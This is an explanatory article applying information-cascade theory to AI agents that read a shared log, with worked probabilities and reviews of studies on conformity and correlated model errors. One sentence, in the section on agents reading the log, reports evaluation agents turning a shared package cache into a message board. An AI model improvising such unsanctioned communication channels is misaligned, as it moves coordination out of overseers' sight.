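# Information cascades among AI agents that read a shared log

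## Information cascades and agents that read a shared log

An information cascade occurs when someone who chooses after others does best to copy their choice, whatever their own evidence shows. Economists described cascades in 1992 to explain why people who can watch each other choose so often choose alike, and sometimes wrongly. AI agents are programs in which a language model carries out a task by running tools and reading the results. Many systems now let these agents work in turn and keep a shared log, which raises the question of whether cascades form among them too.

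In a hypothetical case, a payment service is losing orders because of a fault in either its database or its cache, a store of recently used data that sits in front of the database. Agents investigate one after another. Each runs one diagnostic test, which can mislead, then adds a line to a shared log naming the component it thinks is responsible. The cache is at fault, but the tests run by Agents 1 and 2 point to the database, and both write "database". Agent 3's test correctly points to the cache. After reading the log, however, Agent 3 decides that two earlier findings outweigh one noisy test and also writes "database", so its test result never appears in the log. Agent 4 then finds three entries that agree, and Agent 5 finds four.

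Real failures can look much like this. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of where errors enter failed agent runs, describes a common path in which one agent forms a belief about the state of the task and sends it to another, which acts on it. In 90% of the failed runs of Magentic-One, a system of several cooperating agents, the run contained evidence against the error, but no agent used it. Both a cascade and carelessness would leave evidence unused, so this figure doesn't establish the cause.

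A language-model agent bases its actions on the text in its context, which includes its instructions, the files it has opened, the results of its tests, and the shared log.

A shared log is any record that agents add to and that later agents read before they act. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), a survey, lists shared documents, searchable databases and "blackboard" systems among the forms such a log can take. In the blackboard system of *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (2025), agents have no memory module of their own and communicate only by reading and writing the common space. *The Future is Agentic* (2025) warns that in recommender systems, one agent's false assertion can enter the shared memory, where every later agent takes it in again. The economists studied whether a later agent with its own evidence should believe such an assertion.

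### The theory of 1992

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, developed the idea independently and published it within months of each other. In both papers, people choose in a fixed order. Each person has some imperfect evidence of their own and sees what their predecessors chose, but not the evidence behind those choices. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch give the example of a manuscript submitted to one journal after another. No referee judges quality perfectly, so a referee who learns that another journal has rejected the manuscript should lean towards rejection, and a referee who knows of two rejections should lean further towards it.

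In Banerjee's starker example, a hundred people choose between two adjacent restaurants, A and B. It is common knowledge that A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Each person also has a private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine tips favour B, but the person whose tip favours A arrives first and chooses A. The second person infers that tip, which cancels out her own, so she follows the common knowledge and also chooses A. She would have chosen A with either tip, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and faces the same decision she did. All hundred eat at A, although their tips taken together make it practically certain that B is better.

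The elements carry over to a log as follows.

| In the theory | In a shared log | In the debugging case |
|---|---|---|
| True state | The fact that the agents try to establish | The cache is at fault |
| Private signal | Evidence that an agent has apart from the log | The result of its own test |
| Signal precision, *p* | The probability that a private signal points to the truth | How often such a test picks out the faulty component |
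| Observed action | An entry: what the agent leaves in the log | The line "database" |
| Public belief | The probability that a rational reader would give a claim from the log alone | How likely the database looks to someone who has run no test |
| Hidden reasons | Evidence that the entry omits | Agent 3's result against the cache |

The loosest fit is between an action and a log entry, because a diner who walks into a restaurant reveals only a choice, whereas an agent can also write down its reasons. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of three decades of this work, explains why this difference matters. If everyone sees the private signals of all their predecessors, evidence keeps accumulating and the public belief approaches certainty about the right answer. If people see only actions, the accuracy of that belief stops short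 of that. A log of bare verdicts resembles the case where people see only actions, but if agents paste in their full test output and later agents read it, the log is closer to one where private signals are visible.

### How Agent 3 comes to ignore its test

Some arithmetic shows where the ceiling comes from. Suppose that the two components are equally suspect at the outset, that the tests err independently, and that each points to the truth with probability *p* = 0.7. Suppose also that an agent whose evidence balances exactly goes by its own test. (In the 1992 paper such an agent tosses a coin, which changes the numbers but still lets two matching choices start a cascade.)

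Agent 1 has only its test result to go on, so it records that result. Agent 2's entry also matches its own test, because if that test contradicted Agent 1's entry, the two would cancel out and Agent 2 would follow its test. A reader can therefore infer both results from the two entries. Two tests both point to the database with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 if the database is at fault, and with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 if it is not. If both entries name the database, the public belief that it is at fault is 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 84%.

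Agent 3 now adds its own result. A test that points to the database would raise the probability to 93%. The test it ran points to the cache and lowers the probability to 70%. Both figures are above 50%, so "database" is the better entry either way. An information cascade is exactly this situation, in which an agent's best choice is the same for every private signal it might have received. The same result holds for any *p* above 0.5, because each test multiplies or divides the odds by *p*/(1 − *p*). Two entries for the database and one test against it therefore leave odds of *p*/(1 − *p*) in its favour, which is greater than one.

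Agent 4 can infer that Agent 3 would have written "database" whatever its own test showed, so it learns nothing from that entry and starts from the same 84%. The same is true of Agent 5 and every later agent, so the log still contains evidence from only two tests however long it grows. Because both tests were misleading, this is a wrong cascade, meaning a cascade on the false option. In the original model, the probability of ending in a wrong cascade remains considerable even when private signals are fairly precise.

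### Good for each agent, bad for the group

No agent in this example has reasoned badly. Given everything Agent 3 knows, "database" is right with probability 70% and "cache" with probability 30%, so an evaluator who examined Agent 3 alone would have to approve of its entry. But that entry leaves later agents worse off. If Agent 3 had written "cache", as its test indicated, and later readers had known that it was following its test, the log would have held two results for the database and one for the cache. Another test pointing to the cache would then have evened the count, and Agent 4's evidence would have counted again.

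Banerjee calls this a herd externality. Whoever joins the crowd withholds information from everyone behind them. In his model, people who do not yet know their place in the queue may all agree to prevent the first few from seeing anyone else's choice. Each accepts some risk of a worse decision if they are early in the queue in exchange for better decisions later in it.

Agents are somewhat better placed than diners here. A diner gets the value of her own dinner and has little reason to eat badly to inform strangers. Agents working on the same fault usually serve one operator, who cares whether any of them finds it and hardly cares whether Agent 3's own entry was the most likely guess at the time. That operator can tell agents to record what their tests showed. The conflict between individual and group makes the problem hard in economics, but in a shared log it depends partly on what the operator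 asks each agent to write.

### Herds without cascades

A herd is a run of agents who all make the same choice, for whatever reason. The cascade above produces a herd, but one can also form without a cascade. This can happen when most tests give weak hints but an occasional test conclusively identifies the faulty component, for example with a trace of the cache returning an order that no longer exists. Agents 3 to 20 might all write "database" because none of them got such a trace, although any agent who had would have written "cache". *Behavioral Social Learning* (March and Ziegelmeyer, 2009) makes the same distinction, describing a herd as agents who all decide alike even though one could still receive a private signal that would change their decision. Each new entry in such a herd carries a little information, because it shows that one more agent looked and found nothing decisive. The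 herd can break during ordinary work if an agent's test gives strong enough evidence for a different component.

The distinction goes back to *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning* (Smith and Sørensen, 1996), which showed that in a more general model cascades might never arise, even though herds must. A cascade can also occur without a herd. If Agent 4 has a much better test than Agent 3 had, it may go against the choices in the log, ending the cascade after one agent. In the simplest model, a cascade lasts forever because all agents have signals of the same quality.

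A herd and a cascade look identical in a log because both appear as a series of entries that agree. Çelen and Kariv (2004), in *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, could separate them because they elicited participants' beliefs as well as their choices. Older papers use "herding" for both, and Banerjee's "herd behavior" means essentially what is now called an information cascade.

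### Agreement from other causes

Agents may also agree because they tend to conform. Psychologists distinguish informational influence, following others because they probably know something, from normative influence, following them to gain acceptance or avoid conflict. A cascade is informational. Bito et al. (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, apply the distinction to language models and note that the two kinds of influence produce the same behaviour through different mechanisms. In a model, a "wish to conform" may be only a trained tendency to go along with its peers more than its evidence warrants. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) gave nine models one private signal and the decisions of up to three advisers. It found informational influence throughout, and the models gave the advisers too much weight where the evidence was weakest.

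In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) apply the 1992 theory of cascades to language-model agents acting in sequence. They point out that a cascade needs a feedback loop, in which the agents' own choices become what later agents see. Even strong influence is not a cascade without this loop. An experiment that shows a model a majority invented by the experimenter measures susceptibility, but it has no such loop.

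Sometimes matching other agents is useful in itself. If Agents 1 and 2 have written their repairs for one date format, Agent 3 gains by using that format even if it knows a better one, because the parts have to fit together. Economists call this a payoff externality, and the standard example is driving on the same side of the road as everyone else. Agents can still settle on an inferior standard this way, but an agent can follow that standard without mistaking the others' choices for evidence that it is better. Diagnosing a fault is different, because which component is broken does not depend on how many agents name it.

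The remaining cause is an error that every agent would have made alone. Language models are prone to such shared errors, which appeared in two studies where no model copied another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) looked at questions that two models both got wrong. On a test with three wrong options per question, random errors would coincide a third of the time, but two closely related Llama models picked the same wrong option 97% of the time. Models from the same developer agreed more in their errors, and so did more accurate models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a legal question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

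Running the same agents without access to the log gives an independent baseline that can expose a shared error, since an error that persists without the log did not come from it. Shared errors and the log's influence can also combine. In the invented case, both early tests mislead with probability 9% if they err independently. If Agents 1 and 2 run on the same model and misread the same ambiguous output in the same way, the probability is closer to 30%, and the error will persist if a later agent mistakes their entries for two separate findings.

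Bikhchandani and colleagues argue in their original paper that a cascade stays fragile however long it runs, because it rests on little evidence, whereas agreement that comes from a wish to conform or a gain from matching becomes more rigid the longer it lasts. In the debugging case, a single new test result against the database, posted where all agents can see it, lowers the public belief from 84% to 70%, and the next agent whose own test points to the cache will write "cache". This assumes rational readers who know how little evidence the later entries add. In laboratory experiments, as March and Ziegelmeyer summarise the results, participants instead grew more confident with every further matching choice, and long cascades survived even accurate evidence against them.

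### Other meanings of "cascade"

In work on language models, "cascade" can also mean a money-saving scheme in which a system sends a query to a small, cheap model first and passes it to a larger one if the answer looks unreliable. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) surveys such schemes together with routing, which picks the model in advance. Researchers who study social networks use "information cascade" for the spread of a post from account to account. Baumann and Starnini (2026) study cascades in that sense in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*. Their agents learn how many of the accounts they follow have shared a post and decide whether to share it too, but have no private evidence about a right answer that they could ignore.

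The term "cascade" is also used more loosely for the same kind of system, which makes the difference harder to spot. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) identifies a cascade whenever earlier agents' positions predict the final decision better than the evidence in the case does. Conformity would meet that criterion as easily as a rational cascade. The paper attributes over 99.9% agreement among large models to "cascade lock-in", but some of that agreement could come from errors or correct judgements that the models would have shared anyway.

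## Calculating how often an early error locks in

When signal precision is 0.7, there is a 9% chance that Agents 1 and 2 both get misleading test results. The risk of a wrong cascade is higher, 15.5% in the standard model, because a log whose first two entries disagree can still lock in an error later. Calculating this risk takes little more than counting pairs of entries.

### The simple binary model

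In their 2021 survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues call this standard version the simple binary model. It has the same assumptions as the debugging example: the two states are equally likely, the signals are independent and have precision *p*, later agents see earlier choices but not the signals behind them, and each agent breaks ties by following its own signal.

The agents are also ideal Bayesian readers. Each one knows *p*, applies Bayes' rule without error, and knows that every earlier agent did the same, so it can work out which entries reveal a test result and which are copies. The figures below are predictions for such readers, and we would need measurements to tell whether a language model reads a log this way.

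As in the debugging case, Agents 1 and 2 write what their own signals indicate, and Agent 3 copies them if their entries match. If the entries differ, they cancel out, and Agent 3 has only its own signal to go on, as Agent 1 did. Agent 4 is then in Agent 2's position, and the process starts again.

### The log as a random walk

Opposite entries cancel, so before a cascade an agent needs to know only how far one option is ahead, not the order of the entries. An observer who knows the right answer could track the lead, which is the number of entries for the true option minus the number for the false one. The lead starts at 0. As long as agents follow their signals, it follows a random walk in which each new entry raises it by one with probability *p* and lowers it by one with probability 1 − *p*.

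The walk stops when either option is two ahead. An agent whose test contradicts an option that is one ahead is left with even odds and follows its test. If the option is two ahead, the odds still favour it after the agent counts its own test, so the agent copies. Ravichandran (2026) proves both steps for this tie-breaking rule in *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology*.

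Once copying begins, the lead in the raw count of entries keeps growing to three, then four, then fifty, but this doesn't restart the walk. *Social Learning of Ranking* (Haddadan and Gao, 2026) explains that a reader who sees a margin of three or more recognises the latest entries as copies and ignores them, which still leaves a margin of two.

The probability of a wrong cascade now follows from taking the entries in pairs. Starting from a lead of 0, the next two signals are both right with probability *p*², and a correct cascade begins. They are both wrong with probability (1 − *p*)², and a wrong cascade begins. Otherwise there is one of each, the lead returns to 0, and the next pair faces the same probabilities. Split pairs only postpone the outcome, so the chance of a wrong cascade is the share of wrong pairs among the pairs that agree:

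P(wrong cascade) = (1 − *p*)² / (*p*² + (1 − *p*)²)

With *p* = 0.7 this is 0.09 / (0.49 + 0.09), or 15.5%. *How fragile are information cascades?* (Peres, Rácz and colleagues, 2017) describes a classroom demonstration that gives a second check. An urn holds three balls, two of one colour and one of another. Students take turns drawing a ball, putting it back without showing the others, and announcing which colour they think is in the majority. A draw shows the majority colour two times in three, so the formula gives a wrong cascade with probability 1/5. The Noisy Channel's *An Information Cascade* (2010) reports the same figure for its version with marbles.

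The same pairs show how soon a cascade starts. Each pair agrees with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is 0.58 here, so it takes 1/0.58 pairs on average. Each pair has two agents:

Average number of agents before a cascade = 2 / (*p*² + (1 − *p*)²)

At *p* = 0.7, a cascade starts after about 3.4 agents on average. The third agent is already copying in 58% of runs, and after ten entries a cascade is under way in almost 99%. Weak tests barely delay a cascade. Bikhchandani and colleagues note in the survey that the average stays under four even when the signals are close to worthless.

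In this model, a log is no more reliable if its agents argued for a while before they agreed. A pair that settles the matter at entries 9 and 10 is wrong exactly as often as one that settles it at entries 1 and 2, because the earlier entries cancel out.

### What the first entry is worth

The 15.5% risk of a wrong cascade applies to an empty log. If the first entry is wrong, there is a 0.3 probability that the second signal is wrong too, which starts a wrong cascade. There is a 0.7 probability that the second signal is right, which brings the lead back to 0 and the risk back to 15.5%. The total risk is therefore 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.155, or 40.9%. If the first entry is right, a wrong cascade requires a wrong second signal, which returns the lead to 0, and then a wrong cascade from there. That risk is 0.3 × 0.155, or 4.7%. The result of one agent's test therefore changes the risk for all later agents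 almost ninefold. If the first two entries are both wrong, as they were in the debugging case, a wrong cascade is certain unless new evidence comes in from outside the sequence.

The table repeats the calculation for other levels of precision. For comparison, its last column shows how often a simple majority of 21 test results would be wrong if every result were visible.

| Signal precision *p* | Wrong cascade, from an empty log | Wrong cascade, if the first entry is wrong | Average number of agents before a cascade | Majority of 21 visible signals is wrong |
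|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 30.8% | 58.5% | 3.8 | 17.4% |
| 0.7 | 15.5% | 40.9% | 3.4 | 2.6% |
| 0.8 | 5.9% | 24.7% | 2.9 | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 1.2% | 11.1% | 2.4 | 0.0001% |

More accurate tests make a cascade start sooner but much less likely to be wrong. Keeping the risk of a wrong cascade under 5% requires tests that are right at least 81% of the time, and keeping it under 1% requires about 91%.

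The order in which results arrive can matter as much as their quality. Suppose four agents run tests, and two results point to the database and two to the cache, so the evidence as a whole favours neither. If the database results come first, Agents 3 and 4 copy them, and the log holds four entries for the database. If the cache results come first, the same evidence produces four entries for the cache.

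### Why 15.5% is a favourable figure

The formula depends a good deal on the tie that arises when Agent 2's test contradicts Agent 1's entry. Agent 2 breaks the tie by following its own test, so its entry reveals a second result, and a cascade needs two matching signals to begin. Small changes to the model remove the tie or resolve it differently, which raises the risk that an early error locks in.

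In the original 1992 model of Bikhchandani and colleagues, an agent at a tie tosses a coin. Agent 2 therefore sometimes writes "database" even though its test pointed to the cache, and Agent 3 can't tell when this has happened. Their equation gives a 24.7% probability of a wrong cascade for *p* = 0.7. Cascades also start sooner: 79% of runs are in a cascade after two entries, compared with 58% when agents follow their own tests at a tie.

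Exact symmetry between the two states matters just as much. *Observational Learning with a Budget* (Wu, Poojary and Berry, 2025) allows the signal to be more reliable in one state than in the other. When both reliabilities are 0.7, the probability of a correct cascade is 0.84, which agrees with the formula. In the paper's numerical results, the probability drops to about 0.75 if the two reliabilities differ even slightly.

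A negligible change can cause such a large jump because it breaks ties between conflicting results. Suppose the diagnostic test recognises database faults very slightly more reliably than cache faults. A result of "cache" is then slightly stronger evidence than a result of "database". If Agent 1 writes "cache" and Agent 2's test points to the database, the odds are no longer even but slightly favour the cache. An ideal reader follows those odds and also writes "cache", so a single entry is enough to start a cascade.

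A small difference in precision between agents can also lock in an early error. The 1992 paper by Bikhchandani and colleagues shows that if the first agent's signal is slightly more precise than everyone else's, and everyone knows it, all the later agents defer to the first. If the first agent's signal is right with probability 0.71 and the others' with probability 0.70, the whole group is wrong 29% of the time. Agents from the third onwards would be better off if the first agent's signal were slightly less precise than theirs, because the second agent would then follow its own signal.

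A hint given in advance also breaks the tie. Suppose an operator tells every agent that the fault is probably in the database, and that hints of this kind are right 55% of the time. Agent 1 will still follow its own test, which is stronger evidence than the hint. But if Agent 1 writes "database", the hint will lead Agent 2 to agree whatever its own test shows. In the same walk, adding the hint raises the chance of a wrong cascade from 15.5% to 23.4%, even though every agent uses the hint correctly. The 1992 paper has a similar general result: public information released before the first choice can leave some individuals worse off, because it makes early choices less revealing.

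Real logs will rarely have the exact symmetry that produces 15.5%. For tests of precision 0.7, a range of about 15% to 30% is a better starting estimate, and even that assumes the agents are ideal readers.

### If the signals were visible

An agent working alone at *p* = 0.7 is wrong 30% of the time, while one that joins after a cascade has begun is wrong 15.5% of the time. Reading the log roughly halves the agent's error rate, so the theory gives no reason to think that agents would do better by ignoring each other entirely.

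A log of verdicts is less accurate than the agents' pooled evidence. If 21 agents each run a test and someone takes the majority of the raw results, that majority is wrong only when 11 or more tests give the wrong answer, which happens about 2.6% of the time. If the agents share only their verdicts, the same 21 tests leave the group wrong 15.5% of the time, about as often as a majority of five raw results (16.3%).

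The missing accuracy is lost because agents run tests without revealing the results. In the 1992 paper, Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that, given the same sequence of signals, people who see others' signals and people who see only their actions behave identically until a cascade begins. After that, the first group keeps pooling new signals, and a long enough run of signals that contradict the crowd will change its mind, while the second group adds nothing to its pool. On average, only the first three or four of the 21 results affect what the log contains, and the operator has paid for the other 17 or 18 without learning anything from them.

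Haddadan and Gao note that with visible signals the probability of a wrong majority falls exponentially as the number of agents grows, whereas the risk of a wrong cascade stays the same. The difference is clearest when tests are weak. If each test is right 51% of the time, a cascade is right 52% of the time, even with thousands of agents, while visible results from the same tests would eventually settle the question.

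If 21 agents work separately, about six will be wrong on average, and an operator who reads their reports will see the disagreement. But if the agents share a log and the first two entries start a wrong cascade, all 21 reports will give the same wrong answer.

### Five hundred entries that count as two

Because copied entries add no evidence, the public belief stays at the 84.5% it reached after two matching entries. A log with 500 entries for the database and none for the cache therefore gives an ideal reader no more reason to suspect the database than a log with two. The odds in favour of the database are still a little over five to one, whereas they would be about 10 to the power of 184 to one if the 500 entries had come from separate tests.

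The ceiling equals the probability that a cascade is correct, because a reader who is 84.5% confident in a cascade should be right 84.5% of the time. The ceiling depends only on *p*. Public belief stops at 69.2% when *p* = 0.6 and at 98.8% when *p* = 0.9.

In their 2021 survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues derive a more general limit, the Two-Signal Principle. Under suitable conditions, the public belief never reflects more evidence than two signals of the strongest available kind. The belief could exceed this limit only if an agent revealed its own signal when the log already contained more than one such signal's worth of evidence for an option. But at that point the log outweighs any private signal the agent could receive, so the agent copies. The principle gives no useful limit when private signals can be arbitrarily strong or when log entries reveal the evidence behind them.

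Agents reading the log can easily miss the ceiling. *Learning to Unlearn* (2025) shows that a naive reader, which counts every entry as independent evidence, starts copying at Agent 3 after two matching entries, just as an ideal reader does. Their choices can therefore look identical, but the naive reader's confidence keeps rising with every copy.

### How little it takes to break a cascade

The random walk also shows why one contrary test result is enough to unsettle a cascade. If an operator runs an extra test during the wrong cascade on the database and posts a result that points to the cache, the database's lead drops from two to one, and the next agent's own signal affects its choice again. According to the 1992 paper by Bikhchandani and colleagues, this holds "even if millions subsequently imitated" the first few.

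After a contrary result breaks a wrong cascade, the walk resumes with the false option one ahead, as it would be after a single wrong entry. From there, the agents fall back into a wrong cascade 40.9% of the time and reach the right answer the other 59.1%. A second contrary result, posted before anyone else writes, would level the count and cut the risk of another wrong cascade to 15.5%.

A correct cascade is just as easy to disturb. A misleading extra test from the operator can break it, but the true option is then still one ahead, and the agents go wrong only 4.7% of the time. If the operator posts one extra result during a cascade without knowing whether the group is right, the overall risk of ending in a wrong cascade falls from 15.5% to 10.3%. The 1992 paper proves that, for agents with equally good signals, public information is always worth having at this stage, because later entries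 add no information that it could spoil. The hint in the instructions did harm because it came before the first choice.

The strength of the public evidence needed again depends on how agents break ties. If they follow their own tests, the public result must be at least as precise as a private signal. A weaker result is enough if they toss a coin, because the second of the two entries that started the cascade may have been a coin toss, and the cascade may therefore rest on one signal. At *p* = 0.7, a public result that is right only 57% of the time is then enough for the next agent's test to affect its choice.

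Bikhchandani and colleagues also calculated what happens when such public results arrive at random, each as precise as a private signal, in a sequence of 1,000 individuals who break ties by tossing a coin. With *p* = 0.75 and no public results, the group had an 81% chance of being in the correct cascade at the end. An average of one public result per 1,000 individuals raised that to 86%, and an average of ten raised it to 98%.

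## Checking whether a log meets the theory's conditions

The 15.5% risk of a wrong cascade is calculated for agents that see the earlier entries but not the evidence behind them, and that never find out whether those entries were right. Each agent also gets a private signal without effort, and these signals are independent and never conclusive. An operator can check each of these assumptions against a real log. Some departures from them lower the risk, and others raise it.

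### Agents have to read the log

An entry can influence later agents only if they read it. Diners can easily see that a restaurant is full, but an agent sees only the entries that its system places in its context or that it decides to look up.

*Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents look up each other's work when nobody has told them that other agents exist. Each run had four agents built on the same model and a key-value store, which saves a value under a name so that an agent can retrieve it later. The instructions presented the store as part of the agent's own workspace, and entries didn't show who had written them. Two of the agents each held half of one calculation. In one run, an agent had to add up the digits of 861298 and multiply the total by a second number, which only its partner could work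 out. The other two agents had problems they could solve alone. The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, mostly in sets of 50 runs, and a second researcher rebuilt the experiment from a written protocol.

In 493 of the 501 runs where a listing of the store showed an agent someone else's entry, across both versions of the experiment, a read followed. The entries also changed the answers. When GPT-6 Astra agents shared a store, both partners submitted the right answer in 49 of 50 runs in one version and 47 of 50 in the other. When the researchers gave each agent a private store that looked identical, no pair succeeded.

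Agents could still miss entries by looking too early. The instructions told them to "check your workspace again before submitting". In both versions, removing that clause reduced the number of GPT-6 Astra runs in which any agent read another's entry from 50 of 50 to 1 of 50. The agents had all listed the store at their first step, when it was empty, and none listed it again after their partner had written. Some other models rarely wrote anything for a partner to find. But when the researchers put the partner's value in the store beforehand, agents from all four models they tried found and read it.

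A log that agents read in turn resembles this last set-up because the entries exist before the next agent starts, so the condition probably holds for most such logs. Agents that work at the same time may miss each other's entries. When they do, their evidence stays independent, but they cannot learn from those entries. An operator may also have a shared log without intending to. Abrahamsson and colleagues cite the agents in OpenAI's evaluation environments that in July 2026 turned a shared package cache into a message board.

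An agent can read an entry without believing it. In one run, an agent with a self-contained problem read a value of 77 that another agent had saved under the same name, noted that it was wrong, and submitted its own correct answer, 52. Unlike Agent 3 in the debugging case, that agent could work out its answer with certainty.

Many logs are too long to read in full, so agents search them and see only a few entries. Bikhchandani and colleagues report that wrong cascades can still form and last forever when each person sees only a random sample of earlier choices. But a sample sometimes includes an old dissenting choice, which can keep the group from becoming unanimous.

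### What an entry leaves out

In the theory, cascades start with coarse entries. An agent that is 51% sure the answer is "database" and one that is 99% sure should both write "database", so a reader can't tell how sure either agent was.

If each agent instead wrote down its probability that the database is at fault, Agent 3 would write 93% after two entries that favour the database if its own test agreed, and 70% if it did not. A reader who knows how reliable the tests are could work out Agent 3's test result from that number. If the test disagreed, Agent 4 would start from 70%, and the log would lose no evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe the general case, in which a person names a number between 0 and 1 and is penalised by the square of its distance from the truth. She does best to name exactly her own probability, so her choice shifts with any change in her evidence. The economist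 Nageeb Ali calls this property responsiveness and showed that it is enough for a group to learn the truth eventually, whatever the distribution of its private signals.

A finite list of options can't be fully responsive, because at least one option will be best for a whole range of beliefs. Lee (1993) proved, in a model with binary signals, that wrong cascades can then arise. A slightly longer list may still help a good deal. Suppose agents add "high confidence" when they are at least 80% sure and "moderate confidence" otherwise. When the database is two entries ahead, Agent 3's test still affects what it writes, since 93% counts as high and 70% as moderate. Copying begins only when the lead reaches three, because the next agent will then be 97% or 84% sure, and both count as high. In the random walk from the last section, moving the stopping point from two to three changes the risk to

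P(wrong cascade) = (1 − *p*)³ / (*p*³ + (1 − *p*)³)

which is 7.3% for *p* = 0.7, less than half of 15.5%. The gain depends on agents judging their own confidence accurately and on readers knowing where the thresholds lie.

Adding options can also bring on a cascade sooner. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that people may settle on an attractive middle option without using their private signals. In a log, "Probably an interaction between the database and the cache" could be such an option. Having many options also does little to prevent a cascade if only one exact answer has any value, as in Banerjee's original model. An agent looking for a faulty line of code can name any of thousands of lines, but a small change in its evidence will rarely change which line it names.

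Agents can also write out their evidence in full, but Jain and Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Interacting Large Language Model Agents*, give practical reasons not to. Raw observations may contain private data, a model can process only a limited length of text, and providers charge for tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

Systems often summarise the log to save space, and a summary can leave out evidence that the next reader needs. Suppose Agent 3 had recorded its contrary test result before going along with the majority. A summary that reads "three agents identified the database" drops the only contrary result and presents Agent 3's copied conclusion as an independent finding. A log that originally showed all the evidence would then meet the theory's condition, because its readers would see conclusions without the evidence behind them.

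A written explanation does not always contain evidence. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* argues that more capable models produce rationales that sound authoritative, which makes it harder for later agents to disagree. That may or may not be the main cause of the agreement the paper reports, but a rationale adds to the public evidence only if it includes something the writer observed. The next agent can weigh "three of 200 cached orders were out of date" as evidence, but not a paragraph on why database faults are common, however well written. Sharing some of the evidence may not be enough either. Bikhchandani and colleagues observe that people tend to leave out the reasons they took from others, and that wrong cascades can persist even when people learn some of their predecessors' private signals.

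### Whether a test can be decisive

Agent 3 copied because its test was too weak to outweigh two others. Smith and Sørensen worked out how strong private signals must be to rule out a permanent mistake. Their condition is about an agent's private belief, which is the probability it would give a claim if it started from even odds and saw only its own signal.

Signals are bounded if private beliefs always stay between ε and 1 − ε for some fixed ε above zero. A test with *p* = 0.7 gives bounded signals, since the private belief is always either 30% or 70%. Signals are unbounded if, for every ε above zero, an agent has some chance of a private belief below ε and some chance of one above 1 − ε.

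A signal on a finer scale can still be bounded. In an example from Bikhchandani and colleagues, the signal is a score *s* between 0 and 1. In the debugging case, suppose scores have density 1/2 + *s* if the database is at fault and 3/2 − *s* if the cache is. The highest possible score is three times as likely under a database fault as under a cache fault, so no score can raise the private belief in a database fault above 75%. If the densities are instead 2*s* and 2 − 2*s*, the signal is unbounded because the ratio between them, *s*/(1 − *s*), grows without limit as *s* approaches 1.

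Smith and Sørensen showed that, with two states and two possible choices, agents are certain to settle on the truth eventually if and only if their signals are unbounded. To see why unbounded signals are enough, suppose the public belief that the database is at fault levelled off at 84%. Each new agent would still have some chance of getting evidence strong enough to make it write "cache", and that chance would be higher if the cache really were at fault. Readers could therefore learn the truth from how often agents dissented, so their belief would not have levelled off. With bounded signals, dissent can stop altogether, and readers then learn nothing from its absence.

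If signals are bounded but can take infinitely many values, each agent may keep a shrinking chance of dissent, so that a cascade never strictly begins. The group can still settle on the wrong answer forever, which for an operator is the same result as a cascade. Economists call this a limit cascade.

"Eventually" can also mean a long time. If one agent in 50 gets a conclusive trace, a wrong herd has a 36% chance of surviving the next 50 agents. In a run of 20 agents, a test that is decisive once in a thousand attempts is little better than a bounded one.

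Checking a log therefore requires asking how strong its agents' evidence can get. If an agent can make the fault appear by switching the cache on and disappear by switching it off, that result should outweigh any number of verdicts given without evidence. An impression formed by reading the code can't do this, however confidently the agent expresses it. If such impressions are right 70% of the time, one of them is too weak to overturn a conclusion that an ideal reader of the log would hold with 84% confidence.

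Decisive evidence may exist for only one of the two answers. For example, tests can prove that a program has a bug but not that it has none. A log is therefore easier to correct when it wrongly lists a component as sound than when it wrongly lists one as broken.

Even strong evidence may fail to persuade a naive reader, which would give ten matching entries odds of about 4,800 to one.

Sato and Shimizu (2026), in *Value of Information in Social Learning*, asked when a better source of evidence benefits every agent in a sequence, whatever decision they face. A source is better if anyone deciding alone would prefer it. Such a source would always help if agents could see each other's signals. When agents see only actions, it can hurt some of them, and only unbounded signals can rule this out. This risk largely disappears if tests have two possible results and agents have two possible verdicts,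 because a log entry then reveals either the whole signal or nothing.

In their analysis, agents whose tests yield either proof or no information do as well as if they could see all the earlier results. Suppose a test proves which of two components is faulty one time in ten and otherwise shows nothing. An agent working alone would have to guess whenever it had no proof, and would be right only 55% of the time. In a sequence, agents without proof follow the log, so anyone who contradicts it must have proof. The 21st entry is wrong only if the first guess was wrong and none of the 21 agents found proof, which has probability 0.5 × 0.9²¹, or 5.5%. By comparison, a test that is right 75% of the time but never conclusive leads to a wrong cascade 10% of the time.

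### Twenty entries from one model

The binary model treats every test as a fresh, independent attempt, whereas agents built on the same model may misread the same output in the same way. Statisticians express the loss as an effective number of independent observations:

*n*(effective) = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Here *n* is the number of agents and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The formula compares variances. Averaging *n* independent votes divides the variance of one vote by *n*, but correlation makes the result 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ times larger. With 20 entries and ρ = 0.6, the effective number is 20 / 12.4, or 1.6. Adding more agents would hardly help, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 1.7 here.

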